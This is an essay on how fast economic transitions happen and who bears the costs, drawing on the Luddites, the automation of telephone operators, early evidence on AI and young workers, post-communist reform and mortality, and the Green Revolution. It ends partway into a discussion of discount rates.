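The Luddites broke machines in the Midlands and northern England between 1811 and 1816, and people now use their name for anyone who dislikes technology. In Nottinghamshire, they were stocking knitters whose trade had used knitting frames for generations, and they mostly objected to how employers used the frames. They wanted employers to pay the agreed rates and to stop hiring untrained workers and making shoddy stockings on wide frames. They often spared the frames of employers who kept to these terms.

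In Yorkshire, the Luddites included croppers, who finished woollen cloth by raising and trimming its surface. They wanted to keep out the machines replacing them. Before the violence began, they had asked Parliament to enforce old laws that restricted the machines and required apprenticeships, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) also records more modest proposals that employers introduce the machines gradually and find other work for the displaced men, or that the government tax machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard and spend the money on men looking for work.

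In modern terms, these were proposals for staging and compensation. The government instead made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and in January 1813 it hanged seventeen Luddites at York, three of them for murder.

### Whether the winners could have paid

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose a power loom is worth £100 a year to mill owners and their customers, and costs weavers £60. The loom passes because the winners could pay the weavers £60 and keep £40, even if they never do. Kaldor thought that whether the winners should pay was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

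If a technology fails the test, no scheme of payments can leave everyone better off. But the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that passing it proves little, because the test is unnecessary if the winners pay and nobody has lost, and the losers gain nothing if the winners could pay but don't. Money is also a poor measure of the harm, because £60 matters much more to a weaver's family than to a mill owner.

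Hicks answered that if a society kept adopting changes that passed the test, the gains and losses would probably even out and almost everyone would be better off, given enough time. That is plausible for people who face many small changes, but a weaver who loses his living at forty does not have enough time for later gains to make up for the loss.

Compensating the weavers would have been expensive but affordable. Raising the pay of 240,000 weavers from 75 pence a week to the 1805 peak of 276 pence would have cost about £10 million a year. That is about 3% of Britain's 1830 national income of around £310 million, or between a tenth and a seventh of all profits, depending on whether one uses Allen's or Crafts's estimate. These figures are rough, because the income estimate uses prices from the 1850s, and the target is generous, because 1805 was an exceptionally good year for weavers.

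Allen argues that wages could not have kept pace with output, because property owners needed the extra income to finance investment. This is a weak objection to paying the weavers. If property owners saved about a fifth of their profits, a £10 million tax on profits would have reduced investment by around £2 million a year, or about 6%. It is a stronger objection to raising everyone's wages in line with output, which on the same assumption would have cut investment in 1840 by roughly a sixth and perhaps prolonged the shortage of capital.

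The practical and political obstacles were greater. Parliament had abolished the income tax in 1816, and the government relied heavily on taxes on goods that poor people also bought, so it had no easy way to tax the people who had gained. Officials would have had to decide who counted as a weaver. Paying people only while they stayed at the loom would have kept the trade overcrowded, so payments would have had to continue after they moved to other work. Paying for decades of lost wages in one sum would also have required choosing a discount rate. Few weavers could vote, and when a parliamentary committee recommended regulating their pay in 1835, Parliament refused.

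Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out what full compensation would require if AI had similar effects. Their model has workers whom AI can replace, workers who help build AI, and others, such as nurses, whose pay rises in line with the economy. The replaceable workers compete with AI on price, so their pay falls as AI improves. To keep them as well off as before, the government taxes the AI builders. The tax rate rises at first and later falls, because the builders eventually earn so much that a smaller fraction is enough. To give everyone an equal share of the gains, the government has to keep raising the rate.

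If a single company controls AI, its profits grow too slowly at first to cover the losses, so the government must tax the builders as well. Displaced workers would therefore need help before the most obvious source of money could fund it. Compensating them would probably be harder in practice, because the model assumes that taxes never discourage anyone from working and that everyone who loses a job finds another. If every citizen received a dividend, officials wouldn't have to decide who had lost a job to AI, but much of the money would go to people who had lost nothing.

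### Telephone operators

The figures for hand-loom weavers cover the trade as a whole, so they cannot show what happened to the people who left it. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed individual workers through a later case. In 1920, American telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Most were young white women, and the job employed about 4% of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then began to replace them with dial telephones and mechanical switches.

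Cities switched to dial telephone service at different times, which made comparison possible. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated these changes from company records and local newspapers. They focused on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched, and the number of young operators in them had fallen by 50% to 80%.

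Historians usually struggle to follow women from one census to the next, because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees that amateur genealogists had linked to census records. They traced about 27,000 operators to the next census, ten years later, and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. They then checked whether operators had done worse, relative to these neighbours, in cities that had switched to dial.

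Ten years on, operators in those cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a fall of about a third. Women who had been over 25 suffered most and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Operators who were still employed were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation. The average loss looks modest partly because many of the women would have left anyway, and AT&T recorded turnover of up to 40% a year. The loss was probably much larger for a woman who had hoped to make a career of the job.

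Girls who reached working age after the change did much better. Roughly as many of them had jobs as before, and more became secretaries, typists and waitresses. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in the same city. Feigenbaum and Gross infer that employers found new work for young women the telephone company no longer hired. Women in their early twenties often found office jobs with similar pay, while teenagers were more likely to end up in lower-paid restaurant work.

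The finding that later cohorts lost no employment is less certain than it sounds. The switch to dial removed jobs that would have employed about 0.7% of all young women in the group studied, and the margin of error on the overall employment rate is slightly wider than that. Feigenbaum and Gross also cannot rule out a 10% rise or fall in wages. In the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch. The quick recovery elsewhere seems to have depended on other employers being able to hire.

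### Temporary for a town, permanent for a person

A town's employment rate can recover even if none of its displaced workers find another job. Suppose a factory closes and a hundred people between 45 and 65 lose their jobs and never work again. Twenty years later, they have all reached retirement age, younger people have found other work, and the employment rate is back to normal. An economist could correctly call the disruption temporary, although it lasted for the rest of each displaced worker's working life.

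Something similar seems to have happened to many of the weavers and to some of the older operators. The instability of a transition is temporary by definition, but it may end only because the people it hurt have grown old or died. A quick recovery in the statistics is therefore a poor measure of how strong their complaint was.

This also helps explain why speed matters. AT&T took until 1978 to convert its whole network, but in a small city the change usually came all at once. Preparing an exchange took two or three years. If 40% of operators left each year and the company hired only temporary replacements, about a fifth of the original staff would remain after three years. Most of them would probably be older women who had made a career of the job, and the company could have afforded to retrain or pension such a small group.

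### AI and young workers

Early evidence on AI points to the opposite pattern, in which newcomers suffer and established workers do not. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall at the firms in the data, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

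Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. The exposed group was therefore 19% smaller than if it had grown as fast as the other. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissals, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at replacing what people learn from books and courses than what they learn from experience.

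They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. More and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and it is smaller in national surveys. But it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. AI probably explains part of the gap, but the 19% figure does not measure the size of its effect.

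Other evidence is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite American government records that show a similar pattern by age and by an industry's exposure to AI, but they also list more than a dozen other studies that used different data and methods and reached a range of results.

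Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Hiring can fall without reducing headcount if fewer people leave. The payroll sample includes only firms that stayed in the data from 2021 to 2026, and it overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations relative to the American economy. Government surveys cover more of the economy, but some do not record the details needed to identify young workers in exposed jobs, and others are too imprecise to track such a small group.

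It is also hard to say who has lost what. A young woman who became a secretary because the telephone company no longer needed her may have been no worse off, and the same could be true of a graduate who would otherwise have become a programmer. But entry-level jobs also give people the experience that seems to be protecting older workers. Payroll headcounts do not record what happened to people whom firms never hired. To find out, researchers would have to follow them for ten years, as Feigenbaum and Gross followed the operators.

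## The Soviet collapse and the speed of institutional change

Feigenbaum and Gross could measure what happened to telephone operators because cities switched to dial service in different years. The end of communism in Europe allows a similar comparison between countries, because governments reformed at different speeds. It was a change of economic system rather than a new technology, but institutions collapsed and later recovered, and statisticians recorded both.

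Under communism, the state owned nearly every large firm, set prices, and told factories what to make. Poland began dismantling this system in January 1990, and Russia in January 1992, days after the Soviet Union dissolved. Both governments freed most prices almost at once, which critics called shock therapy. The old system of orders and deliveries had stopped working before there were courts, banks and tax offices fit to replace it.

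### Output and life expectancy

In a 2000 review for the IMF, Stanley Fischer and Ratna Sahay report that output fell in all 25 countries they studied, by more than 40% on average. Poland's output fell by 13.7% and began to recover after 1991. Russia's fell by 46.5% and did not reach its lowest point until 1998. By 1999, Polish output was 28% above its level before the reforms, while Russian output was 41% below. Russia took until about 2008 to produce as much as it had in 1989.

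These figures probably exaggerate the loss. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2001) argues that communist and post-communist statistics were deeply flawed. Statisticians missed much of the new private and untaxed trade, and some of the lost output was weapons or goods that nobody wanted.

Deaths are harder to miscount. *The end of the Soviet Union's anti-alcohol campaign* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2013) reports that life expectancy for Russian men fell from 64.2 years in 1990 to 57.6 in 1994. It recovered somewhat, fell again after a financial crisis in 1998, and did not regain its 1990 level until about 2012. In Poland, men's life expectancy dipped by a few months around 1991 and then rose.

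*Did Living Standards Converge?* (Brzezinski, 2026) combines consumption, life expectancy, leisure and inequality into a single measure of welfare. In 2019, Russia's output per person was 57% of Germany's, but its welfare was 29%. Poland's output per person was 62% of Germany's, and its welfare was 52%. Russian output per person nearly doubled between 1990 and 2019, while welfare rose by about 45%. Some of Russia's shortfall predates the transition, since Russians already died younger than Germans in 1990. The inequality data are also weak. Still, judging the transition by output alone would miss much of the harm.

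### The dispute over mass privatisation

Researchers broadly agree that heavy drinking killed many of the men who died in these years, but they disagree about what caused it. One possible cause is mass privatisation, in which governments quickly gave away large state firms to citizens through vouchers or to the firms' managers and workers.

In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years by these methods. Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8% rise in male mortality and a large rise in male unemployment. Where more than 45% of people belonged to a social organisation, such as a church or trade union, the link with mortality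 was not statistically significant.

The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). Stuckler and colleagues had found the link in the former Soviet Union but not in central and eastern Europe, so Earle and Gehlbach focused on the former Soviet countries and made three changes to the analysis. They recoded mass privatisation to match the published definition, allowed a year or two for the policy to affect deaths, and accounted for each country's long-term mortality trend. Any one change weakened the result substantially, and any two removed it. A second group of critics, using the same data, also rejected the finding.

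In *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist mortality?*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2010) accused their critics of "data torture" and of making biologically implausible assumptions. They have a point about the delay between privatisation and deaths, because a man who loses his job can drink himself to death within months. But recoding a variable to match its own definition isn't data torture. Countries' death rates were also already following different trends, and the cross-country result is too fragile to rely on.

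A later study had a better design. In *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns*, Azarova, Irdam and colleagues (2017) chose 20 towns in European Russia that each depended on one large company. In ten of them, at least 90% of the company's shares had passed into private hands within two years. In the other ten, less than half had done so in any two-year period. The two groups were similar in population, income, health provision and earlier mortality. Interviewers asked nearly 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners.

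By the end of 1998, about 11% of the men in the fast towns had died, compared with 9% in the slow towns. After adjusting for age, drinking, smoking and other differences, Azarova and colleagues estimated that men's mortality was 13% higher in the fast towns, with a margin of error from 1% to 26%. The two groups of towns had shown no such difference between 1985 and 1991, and there was none among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s. The results for women were in the same direction but usually not statistically significant.

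Respondents had to remember events from 20 years earlier, and the towns may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Stuckler, King and McKee also co-wrote the study, so it was not an independent check. The study is still the best evidence that the speed of privatisation caused deaths. One likely reason is that the main employer in such towns had often provided housing, health care and nurseries, which local councils could not afford to take over.

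The effect is too small to explain most of the crisis. According to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*, premature deaths among Russian men rose 68%, from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994. A 13% effect would account for roughly a quarter of that rise, and only in places that privatised quickly.

### The alcohol explanation

Bhattacharya and colleagues blame the rise in death rates in the 1990s on the end of Mikhail Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign. The campaign ran from 1985 to 1988 and cut official alcohol sales by as much as two-thirds, and they estimate that it prevented about 400,000 deaths a year. Regions where people had drunk most heavily had the largest fall in death rates during the campaign and the largest rise in the 1990s. On this account, many of the men who died in 1994 would have died several years earlier without the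 campaign.

Estimates of excess deaths across the region in the 1990s range from UNICEF's 3.26 million to about seven million in *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2023). Anyone who treats the unusually low death rates of the late 1980s as normal will attribute more deaths to the transition than someone who starts from the longer trend.

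Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the regional data in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?* and found that the alcohol result depended on a group of thinly populated regions in the Far East. The result disappeared in the rest of Russia, where about 80% of the population lived. This isn't decisive, because they picked the group partly by checking which regions influenced the estimate most, and an estimate will usually weaken when the regions that most support it are removed. Their separate test on 534 towns in European Russia, which also found no robust link, is more persuasive.

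They also point to Hungary, which had no such campaign but where death rates among men aged 35 to 39 were 45% higher in 1994 than in 1988. Alcohol policy therefore cannot fully explain the rise in deaths across the region, although it probably made the Russian figures look worse than the transition alone would have.

### People who were young at the time

*Transition from Plan to Market, Height and Well-Being* (Adserà, Dalla Pozza and colleagues, 2019) uses a 2016 survey of about 51,000 people in 29 post-communist countries and five others. Because governments freed prices in different years, the researchers could separate the effect of reform from the effect of being born in a particular year. People born in the year of the reform, or the year before, were about 1 cm shorter than their country's trend predicted. The effect came mainly from the poorer countries. Falling incomes explained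 part of it, and worsening health care probably explained more.

Average height had already begun to fall among children born a few years before the reforms, so the failing old system seems to have caused some of the deprivation. Governments may even have freed prices because food was short.

As adults, though, these children were slightly more satisfied with their lives than people born earlier or later, perhaps because more of them had gone to university. The difference disappeared when Adserà and colleagues used the extent of reform instead of its date, but they still found no sign of lasting unhappiness. People who had been 18 to 25 at the time were 0.04 points less satisfied than others on a five-point scale.

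That is an encouraging result for the survivors, but the survey could not include a man who had died at 45 in 1994.

### The arguments for fast and gradual reform

Leszek Balcerowicz, the finance minister who led Poland's reforms, argued that the fall of a regime brings a short period of "extraordinary politics", when people will accept sacrifices they would normally reject. A government that spreads its reforms over ten years may lose power before it finishes them.

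Vested interests are another reason to hurry. If a government frees foreign trade but keeps the domestic price of oil far below the world price, anyone with an export licence can buy oil cheaply at home and sell it abroad for an enormous profit. They will then spend some of that profit on politicians who promise to leave the system as it is. The political scientist Joel Hellman argued in *Winners Take All* (1998) that such early winners, more than the workers who lost their jobs, blocked further reform. EPICENTER's *In Defence of Shock Therapy* quotes the economist Anders Åslund: "If the rent seekers were not beaten early on, they tended to win."

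Gradualists replied that markets depend on institutions no government can create overnight. A new owner will invest in a factory if courts enforce contracts and protect his shares. Without such courts, he may do better by selling the machines and moving the money abroad. Unemployment insurance also depends on institutions, since it needs offices, trained staff and tax revenue. Popov (2007), in *Lessons from 15 Years of Reform*, attributes the slump largely to weak state institutions and to distortions inherited from central planning, such as oversized and badly specialised factories. If he is right, faster reform would not have removed the main causes.

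In defense of fast reform, the Cato Institute argues that waiting for good institutions could easily have meant no reform at all. It also argues that after 25 years, the rapid reformers had better institutions than the gradual ones.

### How the countries fared

The IMF review gives output figures for the first decade. The labels for pace in this table are approximate.

| Country | Pace of reform | Fall in output, 1989 to lowest year | Output in 1999, as % of level before reform |
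|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Fast | 13.7% (1991) | 128 |
| Hungary | Called gradual | 18.1% (1993) | 99 |
| Estonia | Fast | 36.5% (1994) | 87 |
| Latvia | Fast | 52.8% (1993) | 64 |
| Kyrgyzstan | Fast | 50.5% (1995) | 68 |
| Russia | Fast start, then stalled | 46.5% (1998) | 59 |
| Uzbekistan | Slow | 14.4% (1995) | 93 |
| Belarus | Slow | 36.9% (1995) | 83 |
| Ukraine | Slow | 64.5% (1999) | 41 |

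Fischer and Sahay conclude that "by and large, radical reforms have worked". Poland's record supports this, and so does that of Ukraine, which reformed slowly and did worst of these nine countries. But among the former Soviet republics, Uzbekistan reformed very little and lost less output than any of the Baltic states. Belarus also did better than Latvia over the decade.

The Baltic states' results look better over a longer period. *The Post-communist Transition at 30* (Djankov and Jolevski, 2020) finds that income per person more than tripled over thirty years in Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and fell in Ukraine. But income rose by less than 20% in Kyrgyzstan, one of the keenest early reformers in Central Asia.

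Starting conditions make all these comparisons hard to interpret. The fast reformers were generally closer to Western Europe, had spent fewer years under communism, and could hope to join the European Union, which gave their politicians a reason to persist with reform. Those advantages could have produced both the fast reform and the later growth. The IMF review argues that Poland and the Baltic states had some of the worst starting conditions in other respects and overcame them. That is some evidence that speed helped, but it does not show that Ukraine would have matched Estonia by reforming faster.

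China, the usual example of successful gradual reform, is even harder to compare with Russia. As Korhonen (2019) explains, China was extremely poor and mostly agricultural when it began reforming in the late 1970s, while Russia was much richer and heavily industrialised. Chinese farmers could move into new factories, whereas Russia had to find other work for people whose factories were closing. Russia's government was also far weaker than China's.

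The labels "gradual" and "radical" are also unreliable. In UCLA's *The variable fates of former Soviet nations*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman agrees that countries which fell behind rarely caught up. But he calls the old debate over the speed of reform "a distraction", because Hungary, supposedly a gradual reformer, followed almost the same path as Poland, supposedly a radical one.

### Speed and order

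Poland freed prices and trade at once and let private shops and small firms multiply, but it kept many of its large firms in state hands for years. The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* repeats the objection that Poland had shock therapy without Russia's rise in deaths. This is a good defence of freeing prices quickly, but not of giving away large firms quickly, which Poland didn't do.

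Russia privatised thousands of large firms between 1992 and 1994, before it had reliable courts or financial regulators. Many of the firms went to their own managers and workers. Fischer and Sahay say this kind of insider privatisation does not seem to have made firms reorganise. They think selling small businesses quickly and large ones slowly could have worked better, and that Hungary's firm-by-firm sales turned out better than the faster Czech voucher scheme. Economists had expected reform of the large firms to take time. A 1991 plan that Fischer helped write began with price reform and stabilisation, and allowed years for legal reform and the restructuring of large firms.

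The argument about vested interests therefore supports speed for some reforms and delay for others. Freeing prices quickly took away the profits people made from the gap between controlled and market prices. Giving away large firms quickly created rich owners, some of whom had good reasons to oppose strong courts and honest tax collectors. In Fischer and Sahay's account, reform in Russia stalled after the 1996 elections because such interests had gained more control over the government. Delaying privatization would also have let the state choose later how to sell the firms.

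But waiting was also dangerous in Russia. Managers were already stripping assets from firms the state owned in name only, and the reformers feared that a communist government might return and reverse their reforms. Poland could take its time selling its large firms partly because its government could still control what happened to them until they were sold. Russia's government may not have had that control in 1992.

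## The Green Revolution and the price of delay

When new kinds of wheat and rice spread through Asia in the late 1960s, moving fast probably saved lives, unlike in Russia's company towns, where it seems to have led to deaths. In Asia, waiting could have done far more harm than the transition itself.

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall, and if farmers fertilise them heavily, the weight of the grain topples the stalks. Breeders in Mexico and the Philippines, with money from the Rockefeller and Ford foundations, developed shorter, stiffer plants that put more of their energy into grain. These high-yielding varieties needed plenty of fertiliser and a controlled supply of water. India and Pakistan released the Mexican wheats in 1965, and the first widely successful rice, IR8, followed a year later. The rise in harvests became known as the Green Revolution.

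Farmers with irrigation took up the seeds quickly. *The Green Revolution and Infant Mortality in India* (Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues, 2020) reports that the new varieties' share of wheat land in northern India rose from 10% in 1965–69 to 81% in 1975–79. In eastern India, where most farmers depended on rain, the new varieties covered only about a quarter of the rice land in the early years.

### Farms, wages and water

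Many observers worried that rich farmers, who could more easily afford fertiliser and pumps, might adopt the new seeds first, buy out their neighbours, evict their tenants and replace labourers with tractors. Time's *The Third World* quoted the economist Barbara Ward, who warned that larger, mechanised farms would end up "ruining the little man". Shaw, in *The Employment Implications of the Green Revolution*, expected the seeds to need more labour per acre but thought they might displace tenants and small farmers who could not afford them. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *It's a Revolution All Right*, United Nations food planners feared in 1969 that masses of unemployed people would have no money to buy the extra food.

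Some of the unrest was real. Time described a clash in Tanjore, southern India, in which 42 people burned to death. By most later accounts, landlords' men set fire to a hut where the families of striking farm labourers were sheltering.

The fears about small farms mostly proved wrong, according to the evidence Ruttan (2002) reviews in *Controversy About Agricultural Technology*. In three districts of Pakistan in 1969–70, farms of less than 12.5 acres had planted 73% of their wheat land with the new varieties, compared with 79% on the largest farms. Tenants had planted as much as owners. Small farmers could adopt the varieties because seed and fertiliser, unlike tractors, can be bought in small amounts. In a study of 36 Asian villages, they lagged significantly in only one, where landownership was very unequal.

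However, the farm surveys count only people who still had land, so they show that small farmers could use the seeds but not how many people lost their land. A tenant evicted in 1967 would not appear in figures for 1970. Some landowners did take land back to farm it themselves, and Ruttan suggests that rent controls and cheap credit for tractors encouraged this.

The evidence on work is more encouraging. In Laguna, a Philippine province, the labour used on a hectare of rice rose from 88 days in 1966 to 106 in 1975, even though the share of farms using tractors rose from 26% to 90%. An early study of northern India found that the seeds had no clear effect on the demand for labour. A later one found that real wages rose significantly in Punjab and nearby areas but stagnated or fell in regions that grew few of the new varieties. The workers who gained had waited much less time than English workers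 did during Engels' pause. Landowners' share of farm income still rose in some places, which Ruttan attributes partly to population growth. He worked at the Philippine rice institute in the 1960s, so he was not neutral, but the wage comparison supports him.

The damage to groundwater has lasted longer. Punjab's farmers grew little rice before the 1960s, and they watered the new crop largely from wells. The government bought the rice at a guaranteed price, and the state later gave farmers free electricity for their pumps. Quartz's *Delhi smog has its roots in India's Green Revolution* lists the falling water table among several reasons to move away from high-yielding rice and wheat. Satellite measurements suggest Punjab and two neighbouring states lost about 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2008. Better subsidies could have prevented much of this loss, but the seeds made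 the pumping profitable.

Punjab also suffered an insurgency from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, in which fighting between Sikh separatists and the Indian government killed more than 20,000 people. The activist Vandana Shiva blamed the Green Revolution in a 1991 book, pointing to farmers' debts and quarrels over river water. But neighbouring Haryana planted the same seeds on similar farms and had no comparable insurgency. Punjab's Sikhs had older grievances about Punjab's powers as a state, and the army's attack on the Golden Temple in 1984 turned many more of them against the central government. The new farming may have made the conflict worse, but it was probably not the main cause.

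### Measuring a ten-year delay

Countries that adopted the new seeds might have grown richer anyway, so *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) uses the dates when international research centres first released new varieties of each crop. New wheat varieties came in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, barley in 1979, sorghum in 1983 and cassava in 1984. Wheat, rice and maize came early largely because scientists in rich countries had already studied them for decades, which had little to do with any particular developing country's prospects.

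They first compared crops within the same country. A drought or a new road affects every crop, but a new variety of cassava directly affects only cassava. Before its new varieties appeared, a crop's yields followed the same trend as those of other crops. Ten years after the release, its yields were 9% higher relative to the others, and after forty years they were 75% higher.

They then predicted how much each country would gain from the crops it had grown in 1961–64:

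predicted yields = sum over all crops of (crop's share of earlier output × e^(yearly gain × years since release))

The result is 1 before any release, and 1.4 means a 40% gain. A country that mostly grew rice got a large boost early, while one that depended on cassava got a smaller boost later. The final step was to test whether countries with larger predicted gains became richer, especially where more people worked in farming. Before 1965, countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize had about the same income growth as others. About ten years later, the specialised countries began to pull ahead.

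By 2010, the new varieties had raised food-crop yields by 44% in the average country, before counting any movement of land or labour. For a country with that gain and half its workers in farming, the central estimate implies an income about 65% higher than without the new varieties, within a range of roughly 20% to 125%. Income rose more than the larger harvests alone would explain because people left farming for more productive work. Families also had fewer children, which accounts for about a fifth of the effect.

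To estimate the effect of a delay, Gollin and colleagues postponed the predicted gains by 10 or 25 years and recalculated each country's income and population. In the 10-year case, the new varieties contribute only as much in 2010 as they actually did in 2000. The figures below cover 83 developing countries.

| | Actual | Ten-year delay | 25-year delay | No Green Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
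| Income per person in 2010 | $7,580 | $6,306 | $4,885 | $3,693 |
| Population in 2010 (millions) | 5,296 | 5,519 | 5,850 | 6,231 |
| Total output, 1965–2010 (trillions) | $724 | $641 | $557 | $515 |

A ten-year delay would therefore have left people 17% poorer in 2010 and cost $83 trillion in total output. Never having the seeds would have cost $209 trillion. Counting the whole benefit as the cost of a ten-year delay would have overstated that cost by a factor of two and a half, because the seeds would still have arrived ten years later.

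The ten-year delay is a guess. Gollin and colleagues suppose that companies or national programmes would have bred similar crops without the international centres, but at least a decade later. Marginal Revolution's *Give Thanks to the Green Revolution* (2021) says such a delay "could easily have happened". The $83 trillion figure also leaves out environmental damage, direct gains in health and effects on world prices.

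The estimate for income is less certain than the one for yields. Adding countries rich in oil and diamonds cuts the income estimate by almost half and makes it statistically insignificant, though mainly because of mining and oil booms in Botswana and Equatorial Guinea. The economist Jacob Moscona used a similar method and found no gain in national income. Governments also directed irrigation, fertiliser and guaranteed prices towards wheat and rice, so some of the measured gain came from those policies. It seems safe to conclude that a delay would have been very expensive, but $83 trillion is only a rough estimate.

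A ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would also have meant 223 million more people in 2010, because parents would have had more children. If those extra lives were worth living, they could offset some of the lost income on an impersonal view, but not on a person-affecting view, where the poverty of people who existed anyway would be decisive.

### Infant deaths

Von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, tested whether infant deaths fell faster than the national trend in places where the new varieties spread faster. They used surveys in which mothers in 37 countries reported the births, and any deaths, of about 600,000 children between 1961 and 2000. Few places had kept records of which seeds local farmers used, so the researchers estimated this from the crops grown nearby and the national spread of each new variety.

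They estimate that the new varieties reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Infant mortality fell from 18% to 8% over the period, so the seeds would account for roughly a quarter to a half of the fall. Poorer families gained more. When the new varieties spread to another 10% of local cropland, infant mortality fell by about 1 percentage point among the children of farm labourers and 0.7 points among other children. The benefit for girls was smaller than for boys and not statistically significant. When the researchers compared only siblings, the overall effect shrank and became imprecise, though it remained significant for boys.

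In India, Bharadwaj and colleagues found larger benefits for rural and low-caste children. Their results imply that planting all cropland with the new varieties would cut infant mortality by about 27%, close to the 22% that an earlier version of the 37-country study implied for South Asia. They acknowledge that state governments may have sent money for schools and roads to the same districts, but they found similar results when they compared children of the same mother. The seeds also did some harm. IGC's *The Unintended Child Health Consequences of the Green Revolution in India* reports that babies were more likely to die within a month of birth if their mothers had been exposed to fertiliser chemicals in water just after conception. The estimated fall in deaths already accounts for such harm.

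UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* converts the results of the 37-country study into 3 to 6 million deaths prevented each year by 2000. Applying the study's percentages to every birth in the developing world gives about the same range, but the study covered only rural mothers who had never moved, so the lower figure is safer and even that may be too high.

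It still allows a rough estimate of how many more infants would have died if there had been a delay. If the number of deaths prevented each year rose steadily from zero in 1965 to three million in 2000, the total would be about 53 million. If the same rise had begun in 1975, the total by 2000 would have been about 27 million. The ten-year delay would have led to about 26 million more infant deaths, or 13 million if the true effect was half as large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly counts deaths during a delay in his model of when to build superintelligence.

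### The people nobody can name

Suppose 18 of every 100 babies in a district die in their first year, and new seeds would reduce that to 15. If the government holds the seeds back, three babies in every hundred die because of the delay. None of the 18 families can know whether their child would have lived with the new seeds. A doctor would record measles or diarrhoea as the cause. But a tenant whose landlord evicts him to plant the new wheat knows what happened and whom to blame, and a reporter can interview him.

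The effects on the babies are harder to trace and much easier to overlook, but they matter just as much. Ruttan argues that economists had largely settled the early worries by the mid-1970s, but that the first impressions persisted in popular writing. He also thinks the controversy delayed the benefits, though he does not estimate by how much.

Caution can also help people no one can identify. If a state had strengthened tenants' rights before promoting the seeds, some tenants would have kept their land without knowing they had been at risk. A fair comparison has to include estimates of these hidden benefits as well as the hidden deaths from delay.

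### Why the case for speed was unusually strong

Delaying the Green Revolution would have been especially harmful because harvests rose within a season or two and much of the benefit went to poor families. Printing made books cheaper fairly quickly, but most Europeans could not read them. Industrialisation did little for the average English worker for decades, so delaying it by ten years would have postponed the weavers' ruin as well as the eventual rise in wages.

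Farmers and breeders could also test the seeds on a small scale. A farmer could sow one field and compare it with his neighbour's before risking the rest. A prince could not have learned much about the risk of religious war by allowing a single press, because the danger came from pamphlets circulating among many towns. A manufacturer could test a power loom in one mill, but once power looms were common, their cloth undercut weavers who had never seen one.

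Mistakes with seeds were also relatively easy to correct. The early rice varieties were prone to pests and disease, and breeders replaced them with hardier ones. *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how imported wheats in China suffered from rust and ripened late, so breeders crossed them with local varieties. By contrast, nobody could withdraw Luther's pamphlets once people had read them, and replacing a faulty loom did not help a weaver who had lost his trade.

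Even with seeds, a local trial could miss slow or cumulative harm. One farmer's well barely affects the water table, so a two-year test in one village would not have shown what a million wells would do over forty years. An aquifer may take generations to refill, whereas breeders can replace a failed variety by the next planting season.

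## The climate dispute over discount rates, applied to transitions

The new seeds raised harvests within a season or two, so the case for releasing them hardly depended on how much weight the distant future was given. The case for cutting emissions depends on it much more, because many of the people who pay for the cuts will die before the largest benefits arrive. In a hard transition, too, the harms come before the benefits. Economists have argued for decades about how to weigh early costs against later benefits, and much of what they say also applies to technology.

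Small differences in the discount rate have large effects over long periods. Preventing £100 of damage a century from now is worth about £25 today at a rate of 1.4% a year, but about £1 at 4.5%.

### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula for a social discount rate goes back to a 1928 article on saving by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

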